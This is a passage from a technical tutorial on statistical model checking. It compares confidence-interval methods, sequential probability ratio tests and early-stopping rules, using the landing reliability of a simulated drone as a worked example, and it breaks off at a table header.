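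Some jumps like these are unavoidable, because n runs can produce only n + 1 different intervals, and the coverage changes whenever p crosses the end of one. But the Wald interval's coverage is too low almost everywhere, and a larger sample does not reliably fix this. For a fair coin, the coverage is about 0.95 with 17 tosses but 0.919 with 40. A common rule in the 11 popular textbooks that Brown and colleagues checked is that np and n(1 − p) should both be at least 5 or 10. Forty tosses of a fair coin satisfy this rule, since both values are 20, but the coverage is still too low.

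Two other intervals do much better. The Wilson interval contains every p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). It uses the variance at each candidate p instead of at the estimate p̂, so it doesn't shrink to a single point when no run fails. The Agresti-Coull interval is a simpler approximation. At 95% confidence, the user adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and applies the Wald formula.

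Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of several methods over all values of p from 0 to 1. The table gives their results, those of Brown and colleagues, and the limits each method gives for the drone.

| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage, 100 runs | Lowest coverage | Upper limit on q after 1,000 clean runs |
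|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.922 | Falls to 0 as p nears 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Wilson | 0.951 | 0.838 | 0.0038 |
| Agresti-Coull | Slightly above 0.95 | About 0.92 | 0.0048 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.965 | At least 0.95 | 0.0037 |

Budde and colleagues class the first three as unsound because such methods guarantee the stated coverage only on average over p. The Wald interval does not guarantee it even on average.

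The Wilson interval's coverage is lowest when the true failure probability q is just below about 0.18/n, the interval's lower limit after one failure in n runs. The interval then contains q only if there are no failures, which happens about 84% of the time. For a drone with 1,000 landings, this q would be about one failure in 6,000 landings. The error is mild for the buyer, because it makes an excellent drone look slightly worse than it is.

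Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of confidence intervals for 50 runs at a nominal level of 90%. For a given p, their program computes the interval for every possible number of successes and adds up the probabilities of the outcomes whose interval contains p. The results are exact apart from rounding because the program doesn't use simulation. Coverage fell below 90% for some values of p with the Wald and Wilson intervals, but never with the Clopper-Pearson interval. With the Okamoto interval, it stayed above 98% throughout.

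A continuity correction widens the Wilson interval slightly to allow for the fact that s is a whole number. Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the corrected interval among the sound methods in 2024. Budde and colleagues, who include all three of those researchers, list it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Its coverage was adequate in the test with 50 runs at 90% confidence, which shows the risk of inferring soundness from good test results. The Clopper-Pearson interval, by contrast, has a proof of soundness.

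### Is average coverage good enough?

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to use exact confidence intervals, such as Clopper-Pearson, for a binomial proportion. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that methodologists have often judged these intervals too conservative, but practitioners still use them widely.

Agresti and Coull argue for judging an interval by its average coverage. They think most users understand 95% confidence as a long-run success rate over many different problems, each with its own p, rather than a guarantee for the worst p. On that reading, a method with 97% or 99% coverage is also inaccurate, and its intervals are wider than necessary. At every sample size they reported, the Wilson interval's coverage was closer to 0.95 than that of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval over more than 90% of the range of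 p. With 100 runs, the Wilson interval's coverage was below 0.90 for only 0.2% of the range of p. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage, and add that better exact methods exist even then.

Several statisticians disagreed in comments published with Brown and colleagues' paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as just as bad as too little. They also compared the lengths of the approximate intervals with that of a more refined exact interval, named after Blyth, Still and Casella, which guarantees coverage. With 25 trials, the exact interval was shorter than the Wilson interval when p was below 0.1 or above 0.9. The shortest approximate interval was at most 0.025 shorter than the exact one.

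The guarantee is the better choice for the drone. An average over all p from 0 to 1 gives only 1% of its weight to values above 0.99, the values that matter to this buyer. Agresti and Coull also tried an average concentrated near 0 (or, by symmetry, near 1), but it was centred on 0.1 and gave almost no weight to failure rates below 0.01. A company that tests one highly reliable controller after another would always be working in the region where the approximate methods are least dependable, with no easier values of p to raise its average.

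The guarantee also requires proportionally few extra runs when the sample is large. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the normal approximation gives 9,604 runs, and the Clopper-Pearson interval needs 97 more, or about 1%. Much of the debate concerned samples of 50 or fewer, where the difference is larger. When no run has failed, there is no trade-off, because the Wilson and Agresti-Coull limits in the table are both higher than the Clopper-Pearson limit.

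### The cost of small failure probabilities

A buyer who only cares about the upper limit on the failure probability q can assign the whole 5% error probability to that limit. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit is the value of q at which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most q therefore takes about 3/q runs without a failure.

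| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million |

With a two-sided interval, the constant is 3.69 instead of 3, as Agresti and Coull point out, and the first entry would be 368.

The buyer could therefore accept the drone after 299 landings without a failure. But this test would often reject a good drone. One with a failure probability of 0.005, half of what the buyer allows, would pass only 22% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 landings, and one that allows two needs 628. The engineers have to choose the plan in advance, because starting with 299 landings and extending the test whenever a failure occurs would give a bad drone several chances to pass.

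No interval method removes the need for many runs when failures are rare. A system that fails once in a million runs will show no failures in almost any sample of practical size. Importance sampling and splitting address this problem. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and corrects for this in the estimate, while splitting restarts copies of runs that have come close to failing.

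Small probabilities also make the half-width misleading. So far ε has been an absolute error, meaning that the estimate lies within ε of p. An absolute error of 0.01 is useful for a probability near 0.5 but not for a failure probability of 0.0001, because even an estimate of zero would satisfy it. A relative error is a fraction of the quantity itself, so a relative error of 10% requires the estimate of q to lie between 0.9q and 1.1q.

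Estimating a small failure probability q to within 10% of its true value, at 95% confidence, takes about 384/q runs. That is roughly 38,000 runs if q is 0.01 and 3.8 million if it is 0.0001. The engineers will see about 384 failures in both cases, because the number of failures determines the relative precision. A 10% relative error on the success probability p would be useless for the drone, because if p is 0.99, it would allow any estimate above 0.891.

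The required n now depends on the unknown q, so calculating it in advance requires a lower bound on q. Budde and colleagues mention two algorithms for this case, AdaSelect and EBStop, which use the data to determine when to stop sampling.

### Averages instead of probabilities

Some questions are about an average, such as how long the drone takes to land. The literature calls a number accumulated during a run a reward, even when lower values are better. Each run now returns a value between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. For landing times, a is 0 and b is 60 seconds if each run stops after at most 60 seconds and a run that times out counts as 60.

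Hoeffding's inequality extends the Okamoto bound to this case. The half-width for the mean is

ε = (b − a) √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

For 1,000 landings at 95% confidence, the half-width is 60 × 0.043, or about 2.6 seconds. It doesn't depend on how much the landing times vary, so it would be 2.6 seconds even if every landing took exactly 40 seconds.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) makes better use of the data. For any time x, let F(x) be the probability that a landing takes at most x seconds, and let F̂(x) be the fraction of simulated landings that did. The inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves:

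P(F̂ and F differ by more than ε at any x) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The DKW bound has the same right-hand side as the two-sided Okamoto bound, but it covers every time limit at once instead of a single one that the engineers picked beforehand. With 1,000 landings, we can be 95% confident that the true curve lies within 0.043 of the observed one everywhere.

To get an interval for the mean, the program finds the lowest and highest means possible for a curve within this band. It gets the lowest by replacing the longest 4.3% of landing times with 0 seconds, and the highest by replacing the shortest 4.3% with 60 seconds. If all 1,000 landings took 40 seconds, the limits are 38.3 and 40.9 seconds, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 37.4 and 42.6.

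Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval and can be as narrow as half its width. On 44 standard benchmark problems, with 500,000 runs each, the Hoeffding intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals. DKW helps most when b is a loose guess, which is common because a program given only the largest reward for a single step has to multiply it by the number of steps.

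They also tested the textbook method, which assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. For each benchmark they computed 5,000 nominal 95% confidence intervals, each from 1,000 runs. The observed coverage was below 0.95 on 31 of the 44 benchmarks, and on ten of these the shortfall was too large to be due to chance. The lowest coverage was 0.908. Hoeffding and DKW had coverage of 0.999 or higher on every benchmark, so both still give wider intervals than necessary.

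### Rewards without an upper limit

A coverage of 0.908 is a modest failure, but the normal interval's coverage can be far lower. Budde and colleagues construct a system in which a run earns a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, so the mean reward is 1. They simulate it 500 times and compute the normal interval at a nominal 95%. Its coverage is about 0.39, because about 61% of the time none of the 500 runs earns the reward. Every observation is then zero, so the sample mean, the standard deviation and both ends of the interval are also zero.

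An engineer who knows that no reward exceeds 1,000 can use Hoeffding's inequality. After 500 runs with zero reward, it gives an interval from 0 to about 61. This interval contains the true mean, but it is very wide because the runs provide so little information.

Suppose instead that the reward has no known upper limit, and that some event has probability τ and reward v/τ. The event adds v to the mean, however small τ is. If τ is one in a trillion, no practical number of runs is likely to include the event, so the data would look the same whether v is 1 or a billion. Any method that reports a finite upper limit on the mean will therefore be wrong for some system that produces the same data. More runs do not solve this, because τ could be smaller still.

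A reward has no upper limit whenever a run can repeat a loop any number of times and collect more on each pass. This is common in models. For example, the drone's landing time would have no upper limit without the 60-second deadline.

Knowledge of the system's structure can help in theory. In a Markov chain with finitely many states, very long runs are very rare. Budde and colleagues prove that limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward are enough to construct a sound interval. But for a chain with only five states and a smallest probability of 0.05, the construction must allow for runs of hundreds of millions of steps.

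Their practical solution is to report only a lower limit on the mean. Rewards are never negative, so an unseen event can only raise the mean. The program replaces the largest values with zero, as in the DKW calculation above, which does not use b. The resulting limit approaches the true mean as n grows. On the benchmarks, the gap between them shrank by a factor of 2.6 on average with each tenfold increase in the number of runs.

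### Quantiles and tail averages

The buyer may care more about the slow landings than about the average landing time. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the DKW band to answer questions about the tail of a distribution rather than its mean.

The 0.95-quantile is the smallest time within which at least 95% of landings finish. With 1,000 landings and a band of 0.043 on either side of the observed curve, it must lie between the times at which the curve reaches 0.907 and 0.993, which are the 908th and 993rd shortest times. The 0.99-quantile has no upper limit, because the observed curve, which cannot exceed 1, would have to reach 1.033. Narrowing the band to 0.01 on either side takes 18,445 landings, the same number the Okamoto bound requires.

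For a single quantile, the exact binomial distribution again requires fewer runs than DKW. Each landing time falls below the 0.99-quantile with probability at most 0.99, so the probability that 299 landing times all fall below it is less than 0.05. The longest of 299 landing times is therefore an upper limit on the 0.99-quantile with 95% confidence. DKW is worth the extra runs when the engineers want several quantiles, the mean and a tail average from the same data, because a single error probability covers all of these estimates.

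Estimating a quantile does not require a known upper limit on the reward, since a rare, very large value barely changes it. But the confidence interval for a quantile may not narrow as engineers add runs. If a reward is 1 or 2 with equal probability, its 0.5-quantile is 1, but a tiny increase in the probability of 2 would make the quantile 2. The interval's upper end therefore stays at 2 however many runs they add.

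A tail average, or conditional value-at-risk, is the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the average battery charge left after the 5% of landings that end with the least. The DKW calculation is the same as for the mean but uses only that part of the curve, and it needs many runs. With 1,000 landings, the band is 0.043, so the lower limit is calculated as if 86% of the landings in the 5% tail ended with an empty battery. With 18,445 landings, this share drops to 20%.

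Budde and colleagues try the method on a model with 17 billion states, in which a collector draws coupons until the set is complete. After 1,000 runs, the estimated mean is 12.90 draws. Its interval has a lower limit of 11.82 but no upper limit, because the number of draws is unbounded. For the 30% of runs with the fewest draws, the average is 8.71, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21. This interval has an upper limit because the average excludes the longest runs. The average for the 30% with the most draws would have no upper limit, because those runs can be arbitrarily long.

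## Testing a threshold with Wald's sequential test

Younes and Simmons used the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to answer the buyer's yes-or-no question. The test dates from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes it as the traditional choice in statistical model checkers.

### Leaving a gap around the threshold

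The test needs a band around θ because its chance of accepting a drone changes smoothly with p. If it accepts a drone with p = 0.99 in 95% of cases, it accepts one with p = 0.98999 almost as often, even though that drone misses the requirement.

The way out is to replace the question "is p at least θ or not?" with a choice between two hypotheses that lie some distance apart. The engineers pick a value p₀ slightly above θ and a value p₁ slightly below it, usually at equal distances. The test then decides between

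- H₀: p ≥ p₀
- H₁: p ≤ p₁

The probability of rejecting a drone that satisfies H₀ may be at most α, and the probability of accepting one that satisfies H₁ may be at most β. The values between p₁ and p₀ form the indifference region, where neither limit applies. For the drone we take p₀ = 0.995, p₁ = 0.985 and α = β = 0.05.

Despite the name "indifference region", this buyer might care a great deal which answer the test gives for a drone inside it. A drone with p = 0.988 misses the requirement, but the test can accept it far more than 5% of the time.

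### The likelihood ratio and its two limits

After m landings with d successes, the test computes

f = p₁^d (1 − p₁)^(m−d) / ( p₀^d (1 − p₀)^(m−d) )

The numerator of f is the probability of this exact sequence of outcomes if p equals p₁, and the denominator is its probability if p equals p₀. A large f favours H₁ and a small f favours H₀. (Some papers invert the ratio, which swaps the limits.) The program starts f at 1 and multiplies it by p₁/p₀ after each success and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) after each failure.

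The test rejects the drone when f reaches an upper limit A and accepts it when f falls to a lower limit B. Wald's derivation of A and B uses α′ and β′, the test's true error probabilities at p₀ and p₁.

1. Every sequence of outcomes that ends in rejection has f ≥ A, so it is at least A times as probable under p₁ as under p₀.
2. Adding up all these sequences gives the total probability of rejection, which is α′ under p₀ and 1 − β′ under p₁. Hence 1 − β′ ≥ Aα′.
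3. Every sequence that ends in acceptance has f ≤ B, and the same sum gives β′ ≤ B(1 − α′).
4. Treating both as equalities, and putting in the errors the buyer asked for, gives A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

We need to consider only p₀ and p₁, because a drone better than p₀ is even less likely to fail the test, and one worse than p₁ is even less likely to pass.

### The drone, landing by landing

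With α = β = 0.05, the limits are A = 19 and B = 1/19. Each success multiplies f by 0.985/0.995 ≈ 0.98995, and each failure multiplies it by 0.015/0.005 = 3. Equivalently, each success subtracts 0.0101 from ln f, each failure adds 1.0986, and the test stops when ln f reaches ±2.944.

A drone that never fails needs 2.944/0.0101 = 291.5 successes, so the test accepts it after 292 landings. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by 1.0986/0.0101, or about 109. Three failures multiply f by 27, which is more than 19, so they are enough for rejection if they all occur within the first 37 landings. If the third failure comes later, there have been at least 35 successes, which keep f below 19.

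| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure comes by landing | Otherwise accept, with no more failures, at landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 292 |
| 1 | Never | 402 |
| 2 | Never | 512 |
| 3 | 37 | 621 |
| 4 | 147 | 731 |
| 5 | 257 | 841 |

A buyer who objects to the lower half of the indifference region can remove it by setting p₁ to 0.99 and leaving p₀ at 0.995. The 5% limit on wrong acceptances then covers every drone that misses the requirement. Because the gap between p₁ and p₀ is narrower, the test now needs 585 landings to accept a drone that has no failures.

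### Why the limits are only approximate

Step 4 is approximate because f usually jumps past a limit instead of landing exactly on it, which statisticians call overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, give the guarantees that still hold: α′ is at most α/(1 − β), β′ is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. Therefore, at most one of the two errors can exceed its limit, α or β. If both limits are 0.05, neither error can exceed 0.0526.

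The true error rates are often smaller than the guaranteed bounds. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Younes's thesis, with p₀ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.3, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the bounds are 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated tests, the error rates were about 0.175 and 0.082.

The drone test matches its error targets less closely because its two kinds of step differ so much in size. A success changes f by 1%, so the test accepts almost exactly at the limit. A failure triples f, so the test can reject with f anywhere between 19 and 57, which can be more evidence than the buyer asked for. As a result, it rejects a drone with p = 0.995 only about 3.5% of the time. But by step 3, a smaller α′ leaves room for a larger β′. The error the buyer fears more, accepting a drone with p = 0.985, happens slightly more than 5% of the time.

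Fischer and Ramdas point out that using the limits 1/α and β instead keeps both error probabilities within their bounds, whatever the overshoot. For the drone, these limits are 20 and 1/20, and a test with no failed landings ends after 297 landings instead of 292. The guarantee seems well worth five extra landings, yet Fischer and Ramdas found that the approximate limits are used very often, including in two R packages.

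They also propose a method that enlarges each update of the ratio as far as the guarantee allows. It never stops later than the test with the safe limits. In their simulations with normally distributed data, it also needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate version. The reduction was small for yes-or-no outcomes, which they tried in a setting modelled on election audits.

### How many runs to expect

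The logarithm of f is a random walk, and the average length of the test depends on how fast the walk drifts towards a limit. At p = 0.995 the average step is 0.995 × (−0.0101) + 0.005 × 1.0986, or about −0.0046. Covering a distance of 2.944 at that speed takes about 650 landings. Some tests end at the other limit instead, which lowers the average to about 600.

| True p | Average number of landings |
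|---|---|
| 1 | 292 |
| 0.999 | 330 |
| 0.995 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 840 |
| 0.985 | 460 |
| 0.97 | 150 |

The test takes longest when the true failure probability is inside the indifference region, because the log-likelihood ratio then changes little on average. One failure cancels about 109 successes, so for a drone that fails once in 110 landings, the average change is about zero. The ratio reaches a stopping limit only through chance fluctuations, and the average number of landings needed peaks at about 880.

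Narrowing the region greatly increases the number of landings needed. If p₀ and p₁ were 0.9905 and 0.9895, a tenth as far apart, a clean record would take about ten times as many landings, roughly 2,900. The peak would rise about a hundredfold, to about 87,000.

The alternative is a fixed plan, called a single sampling plan, like the earlier ones that allowed one or two failures. For the drone, the smallest such plan that meets both error limits is 1,044 landings with at most nine failures. Its users can also stop early, at the tenth failure or the 1,035th success. The sequential test needs fewer landings on average for every value of p, and less than half as many when p is 0.985.

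Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that when p is exactly p₀ or exactly p₁, no test with errors as small as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average. The result doesn't extend to values of p inside the indifference region. It also compares tests by their true error probabilities, and with Wald's approximate limits, these aren't exactly the error probabilities the user requested.

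Inside the region, a fixed plan can need fewer landings than the sequential test does on average. If the buyer tightened both error limits to 0.001, the sequential test's average would peak at about 4,500 landings, while a fixed plan would need about 3,600. The bibliography of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* lists work from 1962 onwards on tests that minimize this peak.

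A fixed plan also has practical advantages. A sequential test has no upper limit on its length and sometimes runs well past its average. A fixed plan is easy to split across machines, whereas a sequential test split this way has to count landings in the order they started. Crashed landings end sooner than successful ones, so counting results as they arrive would include too many failures early on.

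### Tests that can answer "undecided", and tests without a band

Every threshold test has a weakness when p is close to θ, and Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014) classify tests by that weakness in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*. The SPRT and the single sampling plan always finish, but they no longer keep wrong answers rare. Tests based on an interval of a planned width do keep wrong answers rare, but return no answer when θ falls inside the interval. A few sequential tests keep wrong answers rare and always reach a conclusion eventually, but they need enormous numbers of runs.

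This last kind needs no indifference region, and a plot that Reijsbergen and colleagues use for all the tests shows why. They plot the number of successes minus θN, where N is the number of runs. The line drifts up if p is above θ and down if p is below it, and the test stops when the line crosses a boundary. The boundaries must widen faster than √N, the rate at which random fluctuations grow, or chance alone would eventually carry the line across. They must also widen more slowly than N, the rate at which the drift grows, or a line with a small drift would never reach them. The Azuma test uses boundaries that grow like N^(3/4), and the Darling-Robbins test uses √(N log N). The user supplies a guess of the distance between p and θ, which affects the test's speed but not its error limits.

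Reijsbergen and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times with a threshold θ of 0.2, a true p of 0.21 and error limits of 0.05. Each test has one setting that is measured on the same scale as the distance between p and θ. Depending on the test, this setting is half the width of the indifference region, the smallest difference that an interval test should detect, or the guess. The table compares the correct setting, 0.01, with one that is ten times too large.

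| Test | Setting 0.01 | Average runs | Setting 0.1 | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 95% right, 5% wrong | 2,140 | 66% right, 34% wrong | 34 |
| Single sampling plan | 95% right, 5% wrong | 4,500 | 58% right, 42% wrong | 57 |
| Interval, normal approximation | 94% right, 6% undecided | 17,100 | 11% right, 2% wrong, 87% undecided | 189 |
| Interval, Chernoff-Hoeffding bound | 99.9% right | 59,900 | 1% right, 99% undecided | 600 |
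| Azuma | All right | 38,600 | All right | 1.13 million |
| Darling-Robbins | All right | 170,000 | All right | 194,000 |

The SPRT needs an eighth as many runs as the better interval test if its setting is correct. With the wrong setting, it gives the wrong answer a third of the time, and its output contains no warning. The interval tests mostly return "undecided" instead, which is better for a buyer who doesn't know how far p is from the threshold and would act on a wrong answer.

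Among the tests without an indifference region, Azuma is faster than Darling-Robbins when the guess is good and much slower when it is bad. In a harder case, with a threshold of 0.5, a true p of 0.501 and a guess of 0.1, Azuma failed to finish within a minute in any of 1,000 attempts. Darling-Robbins gave the right answer every time, after 27 million runs on average. That many runs is practical for the coin tosses that Reijsbergen and colleagues simulated, but not for landings in a physics simulator. The error limits for both tests also assume that p never exactly equals θ, a case that no amount of sampling can confirm.

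Younes designed a compromise that adds "undecided" to the SPRT by running two of them on the same landings. For the drone, one test would set 0.995 against 0.99 and the other 0.99 against 0.985. If both accept, the drone passes, if both reject, it fails, and if they disagree, the result is "undecided". A drone that misses the requirement can pass only if the upper test makes an error, and one that meets it can fail only if the lower test does, so the 5% limits now apply right up to the threshold. A clean record takes 585 landings, when the slower of the two tests accepts. (Bayesian tests, which replace p₀ and p₁ with a prior distribution over p, are a further option.)

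### Several requirements at once

The buyer might also require a probability of at least 0.95 that the drone finishes with a fifth of its battery left, and of at least 0.999 that it stays out of a neighbour's garden. The engineers can test each requirement separately and accept the drone if it passes all three tests. *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* (Younes and Simmons, 2006) bounds the error probabilities of this combined verdict.

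- A drone that meets every requirement fails if at least one test wrongly rejects it. The probability of this is at most the sum of the tests' α values.
- A drone that misses a requirement passes only if the test of that requirement wrongly accepts it. The probability of this is at most the largest β.

If α and β are both 0.05 in each test, the buyer would accept a bad drone at most 5% of the time but might reject a good one up to 15% of the time. To reduce the 15% to 5%, the engineers can divide α by three and leave β unchanged. In the landing test, this raises the upper limit from 19 to 57, so an early rejection requires four failures instead of three, and acceptance without any failures requires 295 landings instead of 292. The engineers can use the same runs for all three tests, because neither bound requires the tests to be independent.

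For a combination of tests, Legay and Delahaye's survey gives the smallest α where it should give the sum. The smallest α cannot be right, because if two independent tests each reject a good drone 5% of the time, at least one will reject it 9.75% of the time.

Negation swaps the two errors, since wrongly accepting "not φ" means wrongly rejecting φ. If a requirement is that at least one of several statements holds, its β is therefore the sum of the statements' β values, and its α is the largest of their α values.

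A requirement that a single run satisfy several conditions at once, such as landing safely with a fifth of the battery left, is one property with one p, so one test is enough. This is stricter than requiring each condition separately. If each of the two conditions holds with probability 0.99, both might hold together with a probability of only 0.98.

### One probability inside another

Suppose the drone must have a probability of at least 0.99 of reaching a hovering position from which it lands safely with probability at least 0.95. A single run can't show whether a hovering position meets the 0.95 requirement, so the engineers have to simulate a flight up to the position, run an inner test with many landings from there, and use the test's result as the outcome of that flight.

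The outer test then works with outcomes that are sometimes wrong. Let a be the probability that the inner test rejects a good position, and b the probability that it accepts a bad one. If the drone reaches a good position with probability p, the outer test sees a success with probability at least p(1 − a), the case where the position is good and the inner test agrees. It sees one with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − b), which is everything except correctly rejected bad positions. Younes's solution is to move the ends of the outer test's indifference region to match:

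p₀′ = p₀(1 − a)

p₁′ = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − b)

Both ends move inwards. The table shows the effect when p₀ = 0.995 and p₁ = 0.985.

| Inner errors a and b | p₀′ | p₁′ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9950 | 0.9850 | 0.0100 |
| 0.001 | 0.9940 | 0.9850 | 0.0090 |
| 0.005 | 0.9900 | 0.9851 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.98505 | 0.98515 | None |

Inner errors of 1% already close the gap, and the outer test becomes impossible. The usual 5% is out of the question.

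The outer test needs an inner test for every flight, and accurate inner tests take many simulations. With inner errors of 0.001, an outer test with no failures takes 325 flights. If the inner test has an indifference region from 0.93 to 0.97, it takes at least 165 landings to accept a position. Acceptance by the outer test therefore takes at least 325 × 165, or nearly 54,000, simulated landings, compared with 292 for the plain landing property. Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of simulations again, which is why Legay and Delahaye describe the amount of computation as exponential in the number of tests.

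Nesting also requires the Markov property, because the inner test repeatedly restarts the simulator from the hovering position. The recorded state must therefore include any memory inside the network as well as the current gust. The error limits a and b hold only for positions outside the inner test's indifference region. A drone can hover in a continuous range of positions, and from some of them its chance of landing safely will lie inside that region, between 0.93 and 0.97. If it often hovers in such positions, the bounds on the outer test no longer hold.

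## Stopping an estimate early without losing the guarantee

Wald's test lets engineers check the result after every landing because its limits allow for continual checking. The intervals for estimating p don't allow for this, so the number of runs must be fixed in advance, and a number that is safe in the worst case is often far higher than necessary. For example, a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 9,701 landings in the worst case, but if five of the first 500 landings fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval already runs from 0.977 to 0.997, which is narrow enough. Computing an interval after every batch and stopping at that point would save landings, but the 95% guarantee would no longer hold.

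Each extra check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With a normally distributed estimate, a single 95% interval misses 5% of the time. If the engineers check again after doubling the number of runs, at least one of the two intervals misses about 8% of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, at least one misses about 19% of the time.

The engineers report only the interval they have when testing stops. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when fewer landings have failed, so a lucky start ends testing early, before later failures can correct the estimate. The reported interval then puts the drone's failure rate too low.

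Suppose the true p is 0.979 and the engineers check after every landing, stopping once the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.01. This happens at landing 183 if there have been no failures, at landing 276 if there has been one, and at landing 347 if there have been two. All three intervals lie entirely above 0.979, and the drone's test ends with one of them about 4.2% of the time. With a fixed number of landings, the interval would lie above p at most 2.5% of the time. Including the tests that end with an interval entirely below p, the interval misses p about 6% of the time, more than the 5% the engineers had asked for.

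### Chow-Robbins and sequential Clopper-Pearson

The best-known rule of this kind, from Chow and Robbins in 1965, computes a Wald interval after every run and stops once the half-width is at most ε. Budde and colleagues explain that the interval's coverage approaches 1 − δ as ε shrinks to zero, but may be lower for any particular ε. Without a minimum number of runs, the drone's test could end after one successful landing, because the Wald half-width would be zero. Mukhopadhyay and Datta's *On Sequential Fixed-Width Confidence Intervals for the Mean* proposes a different sequential procedure, but its coverage result also concerns the limit as the width shrinks to zero.

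Replacing the Wald interval with a sound one gives "sequential Clopper-Pearson", the rule in the example above. In *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017) ran it 200 times for each of seven probabilities, with ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence. The estimate was within 0.01 of the true probability p in 94% of runs when p was 0.02, and in 94.5% when p was 0.5. With 200 repetitions, chance alone moves these figures by about 1.5 percentage points, so they don't prove that coverage is below 95%. The size of some errors is stronger evidence, such as an estimate of 0.484 when p was 0.5.

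Budde and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of these stopping rules, as they had for fixed samples, by considering every combination of successes and runs at which a rule can stop. With ε = 0.05 and a nominal confidence level of 90%, both Chow-Robbins and sequential Clopper-Pearson had coverage below 90% for some values of p. Several tools still use such rules by default.

### Choosing the number of runs beforehand

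The simplest remedy is to calculate the worst-case number of landings in advance and run that many regardless of the results. Budde and colleagues recommend doing this with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires 290 runs for their test case of ε = 0.05 at 90% confidence. They compared it with Chen's sequential rule, which adjusts the required number of runs to the current estimate. Chen's rule had adequate coverage in every test, but nobody has proved that it always does. It needed more than 290 runs for many values of p and fewer only when p was close to 0 or 1.

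The drone's p is close to 1, so the worst case is a poor guide. Two stages make better use of the data. The engineers spend part of the error budget δ on a rough interval for p, then use the rest to calculate how many runs are enough for every p in that interval. Jegourel and colleagues do the second step with a bound by Massart, which is sharper than Okamoto's when p is far from 0.5. For a failure probability q below 0.5, it requires

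n ≥ 2(3q + ε)(3(1 − q) − ε) ln(2/δ) / (9ε²)

At q = 0.5 this is almost the same as the Okamoto bound, but it falls steeply as q gets smaller.

Suppose the first stage is 500 landings with five failures, and the engineers allot it 0.01 of the allowed 0.05 error probability. The upper end of the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for q is 0.028. With q = 0.028, ε = 0.01 and the remaining error probability of 0.04, the formula gives about 2,400 landings. The engineers run that many new landings and compute the estimate from those alone. The two stages together take about 2,900 landings instead of 9,701. The estimate can be off by more than 0.01 only if the first-stage interval misses q, which has probability at most 0.01, or if the second stage produces an error that large even though the interval contains q, which has probability at most 0.04. The total is at most 0.05.

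Jegourel and colleagues' own algorithm recalculates the rough interval and the target after every run. When p was 0.01 (or, by symmetry, 0.99), it stopped after 1,229 runs on average, and its measured coverage was at least 0.99 for all seven probabilities. But their proof assumes a fixed n, so it does not cover this algorithm, which changes the target as it runs. The version with a single rough interval and new runs does not have this problem.

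Another option is to keep sequential Clopper-Pearson but make every interval stricter. Frey's method calculates in advance how strict the intervals must be for the whole procedure to have coverage of 1 − δ. The method is sound, but it requires counting every sequence of outcomes that leads to each stopping point. Jegourel and colleagues could not get results for any ε below 0.1 because the counts exceeded 10³⁰⁹, which their software could not store.

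### Splitting the error budget over planned checks

A more flexible remedy gives each check its own share of δ. If the shares add up to at most δ, the probability that any of the intervals misses p is also at most δ, so the engineers can stop at any check for any reason. They can also report the overlap of all the intervals so far. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any sound interval and any schedule of checks fixed in advance.

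The number of checks need not be known. Shares proportional to 1/i² have a finite total, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The share of check i is therefore

δᵢ = 6δ / (π²i²)

With δ = 0.05, the first check gets 0.0304 and the tenth gets 0.000304. The half-width of a Hoeffding interval (the Okamoto interval, for yes-or-no outcomes) is proportional to √ln(2/δ). At the tenth check it is therefore wider than a single-look interval from the same runs by a factor of

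√( ln(2/0.000304) / ln(2/0.05) ) = √(8.79/3.69) ≈ 1.54

Getting the original width back takes 2.38 times as many runs.

The table gives this factor for three ways of splitting a budget of 0.05.

| Check | Shares proportional to 1/i² | Each share half the last | Ten equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
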